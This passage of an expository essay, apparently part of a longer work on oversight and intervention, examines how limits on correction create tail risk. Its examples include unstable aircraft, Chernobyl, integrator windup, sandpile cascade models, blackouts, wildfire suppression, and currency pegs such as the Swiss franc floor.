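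Stein's lecture, published as Stein (2003), is based on three facts about unstable systems. They are harder to control than stable ones, by an amount that engineers can calculate. Their controllers are critical, so if the controller of an unstable aircraft fails, the pilot ejects or dies. Even with a working controller, these systems are only locally stable, which means that a controller with limited power can't reverse a large enough deviation.

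The third fact again concerns the recoverable region. Stein added that limiting the speed of the correction creates such a region, just as limiting its strength does. In simulations of the X-29, an experimental airplane with forward-swept wings, small commands produced ordinary responses. Larger commands required the control surfaces to move at their maximum speed, and the airplane diverged when the commands were only slightly larger still.

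For the first fact Stein used a result by Hendrik Bode. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback changes the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω, so that values below 1 are improvements. For a linear system whose control loop responds weakly enough at high frequencies,

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the runaway rates).

The runaway rates are the speeds at which the unstable parts of the loop would grow without control. The rate a in this section's model is one example. For a stable loop the right side is zero, so any improvement at some frequencies requires an equal worsening, measured in logarithms, at others. Stein compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it. For an unstable loop the worsening has to exceed the improvement.

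The worsening also has to fit into the range of frequencies where the equipment still responds as intended. The X-29 ran away at a rate of 6 per second in its worst conditions, and Stein put its usable range at about 40 radians per second. Good control up to 3 radians per second therefore meant amplifying some faster disturbances by a factor of at least 1.75. Several design teams failed to meet the military's stability margins, and the airplane flew only under a special exemption. Grauer rechecked Stein's analysis for NASA in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* and confirmed its general insights and its numbers. But Grauer attributed the limit of 40 to the interaction between actuators and control law, while Stein had attributed it mainly to the airframe and the computer's sampling rate. Grauer also judged the method too imprecise for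 design work.

Bode's integral conserves sensitivity across frequencies, not across sizes of deviation, so it doesn't prove that suppressing small failures must create large ones. In a linear system, S(ω) is the same for a tiny disturbance and a huge one, and Gaussian disturbances produce Gaussian deviations however the designer shapes S. If most disturbances are slow, giving up performance at high frequencies to suppress them may reduce deviations of every size. The integral is still a useful analogy for tail risk, and there is one practical link between them, because the amplified disturbances use up correction and bring a capped controller closer to saturation.

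### The Gripen crash

On 2 February 1989 a prototype of the Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, crashed while landing on one of its first test flights. The pilot escaped with minor injuries. The airplane was unstable by design, though it ran away only about half as fast as the X-29. According to the press reports Stein had at the time, the control hardware had worked, and the fault was in how the control program behaved when the control surfaces could not move fast enough. According to the historical notes in the 2003 version, investigators did blame unstable oscillations involving saturated actuators.

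A control surface that swings twice as far at the same frequency has to move twice as fast. If its speed is limited, the controller can make small corrections quickly but large ones only slowly, and a late correction can feed an oscillation instead of damping it. Engineers can learn little about this problem from test flights with small disturbances.

Saab's engineers rewrote the control program, but a second Gripen crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons. Another redesign succeeded. Stein had warned in 1989 that such repairs have a drawback, because a controller designed to require less speed from the equipment it drives performs worse against ordinary disturbances. In an unstable airplane, improving everyday control can reduce the margin against large deviations, since both depend on the same equipment.

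### Chernobyl

Stein's other example is the Chernobyl reactor, which exploded on 26 April 1986. The facts come from a seminar held that year, before later inquiries revised parts of the story. The interpretation in terms of control is Stein's own.

The reactor was stable at its normal power of 3,200 megawatts of heat. At low power, more steam in the cooling tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction, which made more steam. Stein writes that the rules therefore forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts. The operators had lowered power to about that level for an electrical test when they failed to engage the automatic power control during a change of sensors. Power fell to 30 megawatts. They raised it to 200 by withdrawing control rods, which absorb the particles that keep the reaction going.

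For a while the power held steady at 200 megawatts. But excess cooling water removed the steam and weakened the reaction, so the operators withdrew more rods to compensate. Only six to eight remained in the core, when the required minimum was 30. The operators also switched off automatic shutdown circuits that would have interrupted the test. When they reduced the flow of water, steam returned, and the automatic control had to move the rods at their speed limit to keep the power in check.

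When the test began, steam built up, and the controller drove in all three available banks of rods at maximum speed, but this was too little and too slow. Power rose to an estimated 300,000 megawatts, about 100 times the reactor's rating. Stein estimated from the final traces that the runaway rate was 1.5 to 2 per second, so power doubled about every 0.35 to 0.45 seconds. People can balance a ten-foot broomstick, which falls at a similar rate, so a controller can handle an instability this fast, but those rods could not from the state the reactor was in.

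Judging by the power reading alone, the reactor looked regulated until shortly before the accident. The signs of trouble were in how much control action it took to keep it that way. The accident is weaker evidence that correcting small deviations causes large ones, since it also required disabled safety circuits and a reactor design that let operators disable them. Stein argues that with those circuits on, there would have been time to shut down even after the rods had begun to have difficulty controlling the reactor.

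### Integrator windup

Saturation can also leave a controller pushing in the wrong direction. Many controllers respond to both the present deviation and the sum of past deviations, which engineers call the integral. The integral removes small persistent errors, such as a room that stays half a degree too cold, but it causes problems when the equipment is already at its limit.

Suppose a system has no noise or runaway drift, and its deviation starts at 10. The controller calculates a correction of twice the deviation plus the accumulated deviation, but the equipment can deliver at most 2.

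1. The controller demands 20 and gets 2, so the deviation falls by 2 per unit of time.
2. After five units the system is on target. Meanwhile the controller has kept adding up the deviation, and the sum has reached 25.
3. The demand on target is therefore 25, and the equipment keeps pushing at full force in the old direction.
4. Only deviations on the other side can reduce the sum. The demand drops below the cap when the deviation is −6.4, and the system turns around at −6.6.

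This is integrator windup. The same controller without a cap would overshoot by only 1.4. A common form of anti-windup stops the sum from growing while the equipment is saturated. In this example, it cuts the overshoot to 0.14.

In a runaway system, windup can turn a recoverable deviation into a loss. Adding a drift with a = 0.25 puts the edge of the recoverable region at 8. From a starting deviation of 7, full correction brings the system back to zero after 8.3 units of time, but by then the sum is about 39. The controller therefore pushes the system through the target and past −8, where the correction it calculates is still more than six times the cap and in the wrong direction. With anti-windup, the same controller brings the system back from 7 to the target and holds it there.

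From 9, neither version can bring the system back. Anti-windup stops a controller from misapplying the force it has but adds no force, so the edge stays at U/a and the cap still limits the mean time to escape. Moving the edge outward requires reserve capacity or a system that runs away more slowly.

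## Can stopping small failures store up large ones?

In the models so far, a deviation has no lasting effect once the overseer has corrected it. A room that was too warm last week is no more likely to overheat today. In some other systems, preventing a failure leaves in place the material that would have fueled it. If a forest fire is prevented this summer, the dead branches it would have burned are still on the ground next summer, with more on top of them. "Load" here means anything that builds up like this until a failure releases it.

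A small failure in such a system does harm, but it also gets rid of some load. Over a long period in which the system neither fills up nor empties,

load added = load released by small failures + load released by large failures + load that leaves in other ways.

If each small failure in the earlier example releases 1 unit of load and each large one releases 100, the 1,000 small and 10 large failures a year release 2,000 units in total. If load is released only through failures, this must equal the load added each year. When a safeguard prevents 950 of the small failures, the remaining 50 release 50 units, so large failures must release the other 1,950. That would take 19.5 large failures a year, or 10 that are each almost twice as large as before.

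This increase can happen without a runaway system or careless people, but only if load keeps arriving at the same rate, no new outlet opens as load builds up, and the safeguard cannot stop the large failures too. Small failures must also release a good part of the load. If each released only 0.01 units, preventing 950 of them would add about one large failure every ten years.

In many systems, stopping small failures does not store up large ones. When an inspector removes a badly welded part from a production line, the next weld is no more likely to be bad. Building houses behind a levee does make a rare flood more damaging, but it does so by putting more homes in the flood's path, not by making the flood larger, as a later section explains.

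Even if all the assumptions hold, the safeguard only changes how much of the same load is released through small failures and how much through large ones. In the example, it prevents 950 small failures and adds 9.5 large ones, so it does net harm if a large failure is more than 100 times as harmful as a small one.

### The sandpile

The best-known model of stored load is the sandpile, which the physicists Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced in 1987. Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013), in *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize*, calculated what happens when someone suppresses its small failures. Their version is a large random network in which every node has three neighbors:

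1. A grain of sand lands on a node.
2. A node can hold two grains. If it now has three, it topples and sends one to each neighbor.
3. Each grain that moves has a small probability ε of disappearing on the way.
4. Any neighbor that now has three grains topples too, and so on until every node holds two or fewer. Then the next grain lands.

The size s of a cascade is the number of topplings. Each drop adds one grain. Each toppling moves three grains, of which 3ε disappear on average. If the amount of sand is steady in the long run, losses must match additions:

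3ε⟨s⟩ = 1.

Here ⟨s⟩ is the average size over all drops, including those that topple nothing, which count as zero. With ε = 0.05, ⟨s⟩ is 1/0.15, or about 6.7.

The overseer in this model can influence where grains land, but not the network, the capacity of the nodes or the rate at which sand disappears. If it steers grains away from full nodes so that only 5% of drops start a cascade, the average over all drops is still 6.7 topplings, so the cascades that do occur must average about 133. If it aims for full nodes and starts a cascade with 99% of drops, the cascades average about 6.7. Noël and colleagues compare the first policy to putting out every forest fire and the second to starting fires on purpose in fire-prone areas.

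An average of 133 could come from many medium-sized cascades rather than a few enormous ones. The equations that Noël and colleagues use also give the whole distribution of cascade sizes, which their simulations match well. The table gives calculated results for three cases with ε = 0.05, and its last three rows are counts per million drops.

| Share of drops that start a cascade | 5% | 50% | 99% |
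|---|---|---|---|
| Average size over all drops | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Average size of a cascade | 133 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Further topplings per toppling after the first | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Cascades of any size | 50,000 | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Cascades above 100 | 7,000 | 7,600 | 320 |
| Cascades above 1,000 | 1,400 | 0.01 | effectively none |

Going from 50% to 5% prevents nine in ten cascades but leaves the number above 100 almost unchanged. The frequency of cascades above 1,000 rises from once in about 100 million drops to once in about 730. Suppression therefore raises the frequency of very large failures as well as their share.

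The row of further topplings shows why. When the overseer avoids full nodes, sand accumulates until more nodes are full, and each toppling is more likely to set off another. The average number of further topplings that each one causes rises from 0.79, where most cascades soon die out, to 0.99, where they barely do. The frequency of cascades falls as a power law of their size up to a cutoff and exponentially beyond it, and suppression moves that cutoff from about 85 topplings to about 8,000.

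A value of exactly 1 is the critical point, the border between cascades that die out and cascades that can go on indefinitely. If grains rarely disappear, the pile approaches this point without anyone tuning it, which physicists call self-organized criticality. The pile fills up when few nodes are full, because cascades are small and little sand is lost, and it loses sand quickly through huge cascades when too many are full. At the critical point the cutoff disappears, and the probability of a cascade larger than s falls as 1/√s, so doubling the size makes such a cascade only 1.4 times rarer.

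With ε = 0.05 the pile normally stays short of the critical point, and suppressing cascades pushes it closer. Noël and colleagues proved that it reaches that point only in the limit where cascades almost never start. No policy of this kind can change the average cascade size per drop, so total harm stays the same if harm is proportional to size. If harm rises faster than size, someone has to choose how many small failures to allow, which a later section discusses.

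### A simulated power grid

The sandpile leaves out almost everything about real infrastructure, including the people who repair and expand it. *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* (Newman, Carreras and colleagues, 2011) tested a similar idea in OPA, a power grid simulation that runs in two loops.

The slow loop covers years. Demand for electricity keeps growing, and engineers strengthen lines that were involved in a blackout and add power stations when reserves run low. The fast loop covers a single day. Demand fluctuates, and a few lines may fail at random. The power they carried moves to other lines, some of which may overload and fail in turn, moving the power again. If the grid can no longer meet demand, operators disconnect customers, which counts as a blackout. The load that builds up here is the demand on the grid relative to what its lines can carry,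 and blackouts reduce it indirectly by prompting engineers to strengthen the lines.

Newman and colleagues found that suppressing small blackouts in such a grid can make large ones more frequent. Noël and colleagues cite a similar warning from earlier work by Newman's group.

One explanation is the slow loop, in which small blackouts prompt engineers to strengthen weak lines. Preventing those blackouts delays the work while demand continues to grow, so many lines are already close to their limits when a large overload occurs.

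Because the slow loop operates over years, this kind of harm can take a long time to appear. An operator who reviewed such a safeguard too early could see its benefits but little of its main drawback.

Not every improvement in reliability fattens the tail. The effect depends on whether the improvement stops small cascades from starting or makes it harder for any cascade to spread.

Linking power grids involves a similar choice. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht ran the sandpile model on pairs of linked networks in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, including two based on real power grids in the southeastern United States. Isolating the networks gave the fewest small cascades but made the largest ones worse. In their idealized version, the chance of a cascade through more than half of one network fell by 70% when the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from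 0.05% to 7.5%. The links helped because the other network could absorb some of the load. With many more links, the chance rose again as large cascades crossed between the networks.

### Do real blackouts come from stored load?

Blackout sizes, measured by the number of customers affected, roughly follow a power law. Supporters of the sandpile account see this as evidence that grids organize themselves to a critical point, but many mechanisms can produce a power law.

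In *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) argue that large blackouts are large because some cities are large. City populations, like blackout sizes, follow a power law. When line failures split a grid into pieces, the piece with the largest city usually lacks power from elsewhere, and the shortage grows with that city's population. In the United States, they found that the probability of a blackout larger than x and the probability of a city larger than x fall at remarkably similar rates as x increases. When they gave the cities in their model populations drawn from a distribution without a heavy tail, blackout sizes had no heavy tail either.

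They also dispute that large blackouts build up through long chains of small failures. In simulations of the German transmission grid, almost 98% of blackouts involved a single split when lines could run at up to 70% of their emergency limits. When lines could run at up to 90%, about nine in ten blackouts still did. Simple models of chain reactions also predict that the probability of a blackout larger than x falls as 1/√x, as in the critical sandpile. That would make the average blackout size infinite, whereas estimates based on the largest recorded blackouts give a finite average.

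If city sizes explain the tail, its power law is not evidence that suppressing small blackouts stores up large ones. But how heavily the grid is loaded still affects how often large blackouts happen. In the formula of Nesti and colleagues, the frequency of blackouts above a given large size is proportional to λ^α, where λ is the highest normal flow on a line as a share of its emergency limit, and α is the exponent of the city sizes, which they set to 1.37 in their simulations. Raising λ from 0.7 to 0.9 would make large blackouts about 41% more frequent at every size, if cascades still split the grid in the same way. If operators respond to many years with few blackouts by running lines closer to their limits, large blackouts could become more frequent without any change in the shape of the tail.

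The evidence that suppressing small blackouts makes large ones more frequent comes from simulations, so it depends on how well they represent the slow response of engineers and investors. Nobody has run the decisive experiment, which would be to suppress small blackouts on some real grids for decades but not on similar ones.

### Suppression bias and the fire suppression paradox

There is more data on wildfires than on power grids, but firefighting can make fires look more extreme in two ways that are easy to confuse. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) name each in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe*.

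The fire suppression paradox is an example of the stored-load mechanism. Vegetation that firefighters save from burning remains as fuel, which makes later fires more intense and harder to put out. The increase in severe fire is real and takes years to develop.

Suppression bias, the skew described earlier, arises because the fires that firefighters put out are mostly the milder ones. It appears immediately and does not depend on fuel building up.

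Kreider and colleagues designed a simulation to isolate the bias. They generated sets of 1,000 ignitions, each with its own weather, and replayed the same ignitions with no suppression and with several kinds of firefighting. No fire affected the fuel available to a later one, so the paradox could not affect the results. Under maximum suppression, the largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% when nobody fought the fires.

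The largest 1% of fires went from 4% of the burned area to 91%, but large fires did not become more frequent. Firefighters in the model can only shrink a fire, so suppression cannot raise the number of fires above any given size. For the same reason, the largest 1% of fires cannot burn more land with suppression than without it. Since they made up 91% of the total under maximum suppression and 4% without suppression, maximum suppression must have cut the total burned area to at most about 5% of what it would have been.

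Under maximum suppression, the share of each fire that burned at high severity more than doubled on average. Average severity rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 (unburned) to 3, as much as about a century of drying climate would raise it in the model without suppression. Someone who sees only the fires that escape suppression would be right that the typical wildfire has become more destructive, but it doesn't follow that firefighting has increased the total destruction.

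Growth rates can mislead in the same way. As the simulated climate dried, burned area doubled every 14 years under maximum suppression and every 39 years without suppression, but it started far smaller under suppression. The faster growth still matters to people who have adapted to the present level of fire, because conditions around them change more quickly.

The direction of the bias depends on which fires firefighters target. By analogy with taxes, Kreider and colleagues call suppression regressive if it removes a larger share of mild fire than of intense fire, and progressive if it does the reverse. In their progressive scenario, firefighters left new fires alone at first and later concentrated on the intense ones. On average, the share of a fire that burned at high severity was 15 to 17% lower than with no suppression. But some fires are too intense for anyone to stop, and letting mild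 ones spread near houses is often unsafe.

Real firefighting is largely regressive. The US Forest Service stops about 99% of fires before they reach 300 acres, according to the Northern Rockies Fire Science Network's *Fire suppression biases fires to be more extreme* (2026). Kreider and colleagues cite long-term US figures showing that 1% of fires account for 98% of the burned area, close to the 91% in their simulation. Field data suggest how suppression filters fires. *Fire lines adjacent to aspen are unlikely to hold* (2026) examined suppression operations in the southern Rocky Mountains from 2019 to 2023. Extreme conditions largely predicted whether defended lines held, while vegetation type explained little or nothing when all fires were included.

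Coop, Balik and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster, bigger, more severe* that a relatively small number of fast-spreading fires burn disproportionately large areas in western and boreal North America. Strong winds and drought would cause some of this concentration even if nobody fought fires. Researchers have almost no landscapes without suppression for comparison, so the size of the bias in real forests remains uncertain.

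### Has firefighting made large fires more frequent?

The fire suppression paradox predicts more severe fires in absolute terms, but the evidence is mixed. The findings depend largely on the type of vegetation and how many years a study covers.

Around 2000, firefighters in Catalonia, in northeastern Spain, began to anticipate how fires would spread and to use controlled fires against them. In *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, Brotons, Aquilué and colleagues (2013) fitted a landscape model to fires from 1975 to 1988, when firefighting was weaker, and checked it against fires from 1989 to 1999. They then used the weather of 2000 to 2010 to simulate those years, in which about 43,000 hectares actually burned. In all 100 simulations without suppression, more land burned than that, and the model matched the regional total only if it included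 active firefighting.

In 20-year projections, strong firefighting cut burned area by up to about 89%. The share of burned area that came from fires larger than 500 hectares also fell, from 82–85% to 68–73%, so these large fires burned up to about 90% less land.

A falling share of large fires need not contradict Kreider and colleagues, because the two studies define "large" differently. When all fires shrink, fewer of them exceed a fixed threshold of 500 hectares, but the largest 1% can still account for a rising share of the burned area. Claims about the share of large failures therefore need a stated threshold, as do claims about their frequency.

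The Catalan projections are weak evidence against the paradox, because the model drew the potential size of each fire from past records. In the model, firefighting could make a fire smaller than that, but fuel stored up over decades could not make it larger. The observations cover only 11 years, and a single fire in 1994 had accounted for 28% of the area burned from 1989 to 1999. Firefighting made less difference in the windy northeast of the region, where the model could reproduce the observed fires without simulating any firefighting.

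Not all longer records show an increase either. *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem* (2026) compares California's sequoia groves before and after systematic firefighting began. From 1910 to 2024, 16.9% of their area burned at high severity. At that rate, such fires would take 680 years to burn an area equal to all the groves. Estimates for the period before suppression range from 232 to 473 years, so severe fire was about 1.4 to 2.9 times as common then.

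This comparison uses the absolute amount of severe fire, which is what the paradox is about. But a surge near the end of the 115 years might not show up in the average, and slow fuel build-up would produce such a surge. The figures for the earlier period are also reconstructions rather than direct records.

The effect of suppressing fires depends on the vegetation, because fuel builds up differently in different places. In forests that used to have frequent mild fires, each fire cleared away young trees and dead wood. Shrublands often burn intensely even without suppression, so suppression changes less there. Brotons and colleagues cite research by Moritz on California's shrublands, which found that firefighting had changed the characteristics of small fires more than those of large ones and did not cause large fires in the long run. They also acknowledge evidence that intense suppression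 can lead to unusually large fires because it lets fuel build up.

The 2025 review *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity* concludes that long-term monitoring of how suppression affects fire is still rare and that the results are undetermined. It also notes that suppression reduced the frequency and area of fires in some fire-prone forests and savannas. Suppression bias is better supported, because it depends only on the well-documented fact that mild fires are easier to put out.

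### Removing load without a failure

The budget at the start of this section includes load that leaves in ways other than through failures. If an overseer can increase that amount, preventing small failures no longer has to produce larger ones.

Controlled burning does this for forests. *Exploring Fire Management Strategies at the Wildland-Urban Interface* (2026) simulated 31 years of fires around a settlement, with simplified assumptions about fuel. With no management, each patch of land burned 1.88 times on average. Suppression in both urban and wild areas reduced this to 1.41, even though the model included fuel. Adding controlled burning roughly halved that, to 0.72. These averages don't measure how large the worst fires were.

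*Controlling self-organized criticality in sandpile models* (2013) describes a controller that triggers avalanches at sites close to toppling. This makes very large avalanches less likely but requires more frequent interventions. Sandpile researchers have also studied a version of this approach that removes grains before they can topple anything, so the fixed average of Noël and colleagues no longer applies.

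In *Controlling Avalanche Sizes in the Abelian Sandpile Model*, De Jongh, Járai and colleagues (2026) worked out when removing a grain is worthwhile. Before each new grain lands, a controller may take one grain from a node, and each removal counts as some number of topplings. Their results are most complete for nodes in a single line, where each node can hold one grain and sand leaves only at the ends.

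For a line of 99 nodes, their formulas give an average avalanche of about 842 topplings per grain without intervention. Suppose the controller only empties the middle node whenever it holds a grain, which happens before about half of the drops. No avalanche can then cross the middle, so the average falls to about 210 topplings and the largest possible avalanche falls from 2,500 to 625. This policy is better than doing nothing as long as the penalty for removing a grain is less than the penalty for 1,250 topplings. If the removal penalty is lower still, the best policy clears a wider stretch around the middle.

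The best place to intervene is less obvious in two dimensions. De Jongh, Boucherie and van Lieshout (2026), in *Optimal Local Interventions in the Two-Dimensional Abelian Sandpile Model*, studied square blocks of full nodes on a grid and asked which grains to remove to make the next avalanche as small as possible on average. The best choices balance shrinking the largest avalanches against shrinking more avalanches.

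Both papers measure success by average avalanche size. A controller that minimizes this average may not minimize the chance of a catastrophe, especially if harm grows faster than size. The paper with Járai leaves to future research how the best policy would change if harm rose disproportionately for large avalanches, or if the aim were to keep avalanches below a set size.

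## What happens when others doubt that the intervention will continue?

People act now on what they think an overseer will do later, whereas fuel builds up on a forest floor regardless of what anyone expects firefighters to do. Currency markets are a good place to study the effect of these expectations, because central banks publicly announce which exchange rate they will defend, and traders bet on whether they will keep defending it.

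A currency peg is a central bank's commitment to hold its currency at a fixed rate against another, or within a band around that rate. The bank is the overseer, and the deviation is the gap between the market rate and the target. The bank corrects deviations mainly by buying and selling currency, and sometimes by changing interest rates.

The limit on the correction depends on its direction. If the currency is too weak, the bank has to buy it with foreign reserves, which it cannot print. Britain ran into this limit on 16 September 1992, when it left the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, a system of linked currencies. *A central bank strategy for defending a currency peg* (Neuman, Schied and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that "frenetic trading" had just used up 40% of the country's reserves. Announcing a rise in interest rates to 15% did not save the peg.

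A central bank can weaken its currency by selling it, and it can print as much as it needs to sell. Mirkov, Pozdeev and Söderlind (2015), in *Did Markets Anticipate the Removal of the Swiss Franc Cap?*, note that such a policy is therefore always credible in principle. But the bank receives foreign currency in exchange, which loses value if its own currency later rises. The intervention is limited by how large a loss the bank and its government are willing to risk, which outsiders can only guess.

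A peg can reach its credibility limit, where traders stop believing in it, long before the bank runs out of means.

### How belief steadies a rate

Krugman (1991), in *Target Zones and Exchange Rate Dynamics*, showed that a peg people believe in needs little defending. Lera and Sornette (2015), in *Currency target zone modeling*, apply a one-sided version to the Swiss franc. Let s be the logarithm of the price of a euro in francs, so that a fall in s means a stronger franc. Then

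s = m + v + γ E[ds]/dt.

Here m is the logarithm of the money supply, which the bank controls. The term v covers everything else that moves the currency, and it follows Brownian motion with strength σ. The last term is the expected change in the rate, multiplied by a constant γ. It is there because people pay more for the euro now if they expect it to rise.

The bank leaves m alone until s falls to a floor, and then prints just enough francs to stop it falling further. Traders know this. Close to the floor they see that the euro can rise but not fall, so they buy it, and their buying lifts the rate before the bank has done anything. If v₀ is the value of v at which the rate reaches the floor, the solution is

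s = m + v + (1/ρ) e^(−ρ(v − v₀)), where ρ = √(2/(γσ²)).

The last term is how much belief alone raises the rate. It is largest at the floor, where it equals 1/ρ, so v can fall that much further before the bank has to act. Shocks also move the rate less near the floor. When v is 1/ρ above v₀, a small shock moves the rate by 63% of what it would without the floor. At a tenth of that distance, it moves the rate by only about 10% of what it would without the floor.

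Lera and Sornette tested this on prices taken every ten seconds while Switzerland had such a floor. The average drift was close to zero and volatility depended on the distance to the floor, as the model predicts. Before the floor, volatility had been about the same over a wide range of rates.

The model did worse on European currency bands, the first that people used it to study. It predicts that a rate spends most of its time near the edges of its band, but *Can one hear the shape of a target zone?* (Arcand, Hari Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports that the data showed little sign of this. The model probably failed because it assumes that nobody ever doubts the band. European governments often moved their bands, and Bertola and Caballero (1992) got a better fit from a model in which such a move becomes more likely as the rate nears the edge. Traders then have a reason to bet against the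 central bank when the rate is near the edge, and the steadying effect weakens or disappears.

### How a gradual drain ends in an attack

Krugman's *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1979) describes how a doomed currency peg ends. Reserves decline slowly, and then, well before they would have run out at that pace, traders buy up the rest all at once.

A small example shows why, using money-market equations like those in *Economic Models of Speculative Attacks and the Drachma Crisis* (Flood and Kramer, 1996). A country fixes the dollar at 1 crown. The public holds 100 billion crowns, and the central bank has $40 billion in reserves. Every year the government borrows 5 billion newly printed crowns from the bank and spends them. The public does not want to hold the extra crowns and exchanges them for dollars, so reserves fall by $5 billion a year and would last eight years.

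Once the reserves are gone, the crown floats, and the new money pushes up the price of a dollar by 0.05 crowns a year. Suppose this makes crowns less attractive to hold, so that at a price of 1 the public would want 10 billion fewer of them. The table gives the price at which the dollar would start to float if traders emptied the reserves in a given year.

| Year | Reserves left ($ billion) | Floating price of a dollar | Gain on dollars bought at 1 |
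|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 0.90 | −10% |
| 5 | 15 | 0.95 | −5% |
| 6 | 10 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 7 | 5 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 8 | 0 | 1.10 | 10% |

If nobody thought ahead, the peg would last until year 8 and the dollar would then jump by 10%. Feenstra and Taylor call this the myopic case in their textbook. But anyone who foresaw the jump would buy dollars the day before, and others would try to buy before them, so the attack would come earlier and earlier until buying early was no longer profitable. That point is year 6, when traders take the last $10 billion at once, two years before the drain would have used it up. If the government borrowed 10 billion crowns a year instead of 5 billion, the attack would come after two years and take $20 billion, half the original reserves.

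With perfect foresight, only the reserves collapse suddenly. The dollar starts to float at exactly 1 and then climbs. The price can jump as well only if the end of the intervention surprises some people, for instance because the bank hides how much it has left in reserve. In either case, someone watching only the exchange rate would have seen six years without any deviation.

Flood and Garber (1989), in *The Linkage Between Speculative Attack and Target Zone Models of Exchange Rates*, treat the theory of speculative attacks as the mirror image of the theory of target zones. In both, traders act in anticipation of an intervention starting or stopping.

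### Attacks that cause themselves

The crown's peg was bound to fail from the start because the government would not stop borrowing. Obstfeld argued in *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* that even a peg that could last forever may break only because people expect it to.

Suppose reserves are steady at $10 billion and ten traders each hold domestic currency worth $2 billion. If the reserves run out, the currency loses 20% of its value. Selling costs each trader $50 million in fees and interest. A trader who sells alone loses the $50 million and the peg stands. But if the other nine sell, the peg will break whatever the tenth does. By joining in, the tenth trader can exchange about $1 billion before the reserves run out and avoid a $200 million loss on it. So each trader does best by doing what the others do, and the market can switch from holding to selling without any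 change in the bank or the economy.

Krugman at first resisted this view of crises, but conceded in *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises* (1999) that Obstfeld had been right. Before such an attack, an overseer has no gradual loss of reserves to monitor. Larger reserves do help, because with more than $20 billion, the bank in the example could pay every trader in full, and there would be no reason to run.

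### The Swiss floor

Investors buy Swiss francs when they are frightened. During the financial crisis and the European debt crisis that followed, the euro fell from more than 1.67 francs in October 2007 to a record low of 1.007 on 9 August 2011. Danthine (2011), in *Market volatility, Swiss National Bank liquidity measures and foreign exchange reserves*, put the franc's inflation-adjusted, trade-weighted value that month at almost 40% above its long-term average. The strong franc hurt exporters and threatened to cause deflation.

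On 6 September 2011 the Swiss National Bank (SNB) announced that it would no longer tolerate a euro price below 1.20 francs. In a press release quoted in *On the Singular Control of Exchange Rates* (Ferrari and Vargiolu, 2017), it promised to enforce the floor "with the utmost determination" and to buy foreign currency in unlimited quantities. The euro rose from about 1.11 francs to above 1.20 within the day (*Recovering Risk-Neutral Moments from Options*, 2026).

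For long stretches, the SNB's limit on the franc held mainly because traders believed the bank would defend it. The SNB did not intervene in 2013, and in 2014 it bought foreign currency worth 25.8 billion francs, Business Recorder reported from the bank's accounts. The bank's statements also helped, and Mirkov and colleagues found 14 speeches in which its chairmen repeated the phrase about utmost determination. On the days of those speeches, the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of future exchange rates implied by option prices was about 0.005 francs narrower, after allowing for other influences.

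But the bank's foreign reserves rose from a little over 225 billion francs in September 2011 to 541 billion at the end of 2014. Neuman and colleagues cite a figure from *The Economist* that puts the reserves at about 70% of Swiss GDP. In January 2015 traders expected the European Central Bank to start buying bonds on a huge scale, and the euro weakened. The SNB estimated that defending the floor would cost 100 billion francs in that month alone.

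On 15 January 2015, the Swiss National Bank gave up its exchange rate floor. Its chairman, Jordan (2015), told reporters in *The rationale for discontinuing the minimum exchange rate and lowering interest rates* that the floor was "no longer justified". In April, Jordan (2015) went further in *SNB monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate* and called the floor unsustainable, because it would have needed interventions "of rapidly increasing magnitude". Lleo and Ziemba (2015) disagree in *The Swiss Black Swan Bad Scenario*, writing that Switzerland could have kept the peg forever and blaming political pressure at home for the decision to end it.

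The euro fell 25.5% in the minutes after the announcement, then recovered part of the loss (Farrell, Bhagat and Zhao, 2019, *Does the Timing of Central Bank Announcements Matter?*). The European Central Bank's official daily rate fell from 1.201 francs to 1.028, a drop of 14.4%, or 15.55% in the logarithmic returns that risk analysts use. It had moved by 0.00% on each of the four previous trading days.

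The SNB's own loss is usually put at 78 billion francs, or about 12% of GDP. Lleo and Ziemba took this figure from a private estimate, which applied two days of exchange-rate changes to the bank's holdings from the previous September. It is a fair measure of the shock, but it is not a loss the bank reported. The SNB reported currency losses of 41.1 billion francs for the first quarter of 2015 (The Local, *Central bank records massive losses for Q1*, 2015) and a total loss of 23.3 billion for the year (Business Recorder, *SNB confirms $23.45 billion loss for 2015*, 2016). It lost 132.5 billion francs in 2022, when there was no floor, although its holdings were larger by then (Swiss National Bank, *Annual Report 2022*).

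Researchers disagree about how much traders had come to doubt the floor. Mirkov and colleagues, one of whom worked at the SNB, found no sign of growing alarm in option prices or trading costs before the announcement, and concluded that the market believed in the floor until the bank revoked it. Jermann (2016), in *Financial Markets’ Views about the Euro-Swiss Franc Floor*, put the implied chance that the floor would last another three months at under 75% in its first months and 95% in August 2014. But Hertrich and Zimmermann, in *On the Credibility of the Euro/Swiss Franc Floor*, estimated that the implied probability of a break rose to nearly 50% after August 2014. These estimates all depend on a model of option prices, and they may exaggerate the danger because investors pay extra for insurance against a surge in a safe currency.

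Money did pour into francs at the end. The SNB spent 86.1 billion francs on foreign currency in 2015, the "vast majority" of it in January (FXStreet, 2016). But the case differs from both kinds of attack, because the bank could have printed more francs and was no longer willing to. People had believed its reassurances, so few had prepared for the shock, which probably made it worse.

### The peso problem

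A pegged exchange rate barely moves until the peg ends, so anyone who estimates risk from the calm years leaves out the event that matters most, the end of the peg. Economists call this error the peso problem, after the Mexican peso, which kept the same dollar rate for more than two decades until 1976.

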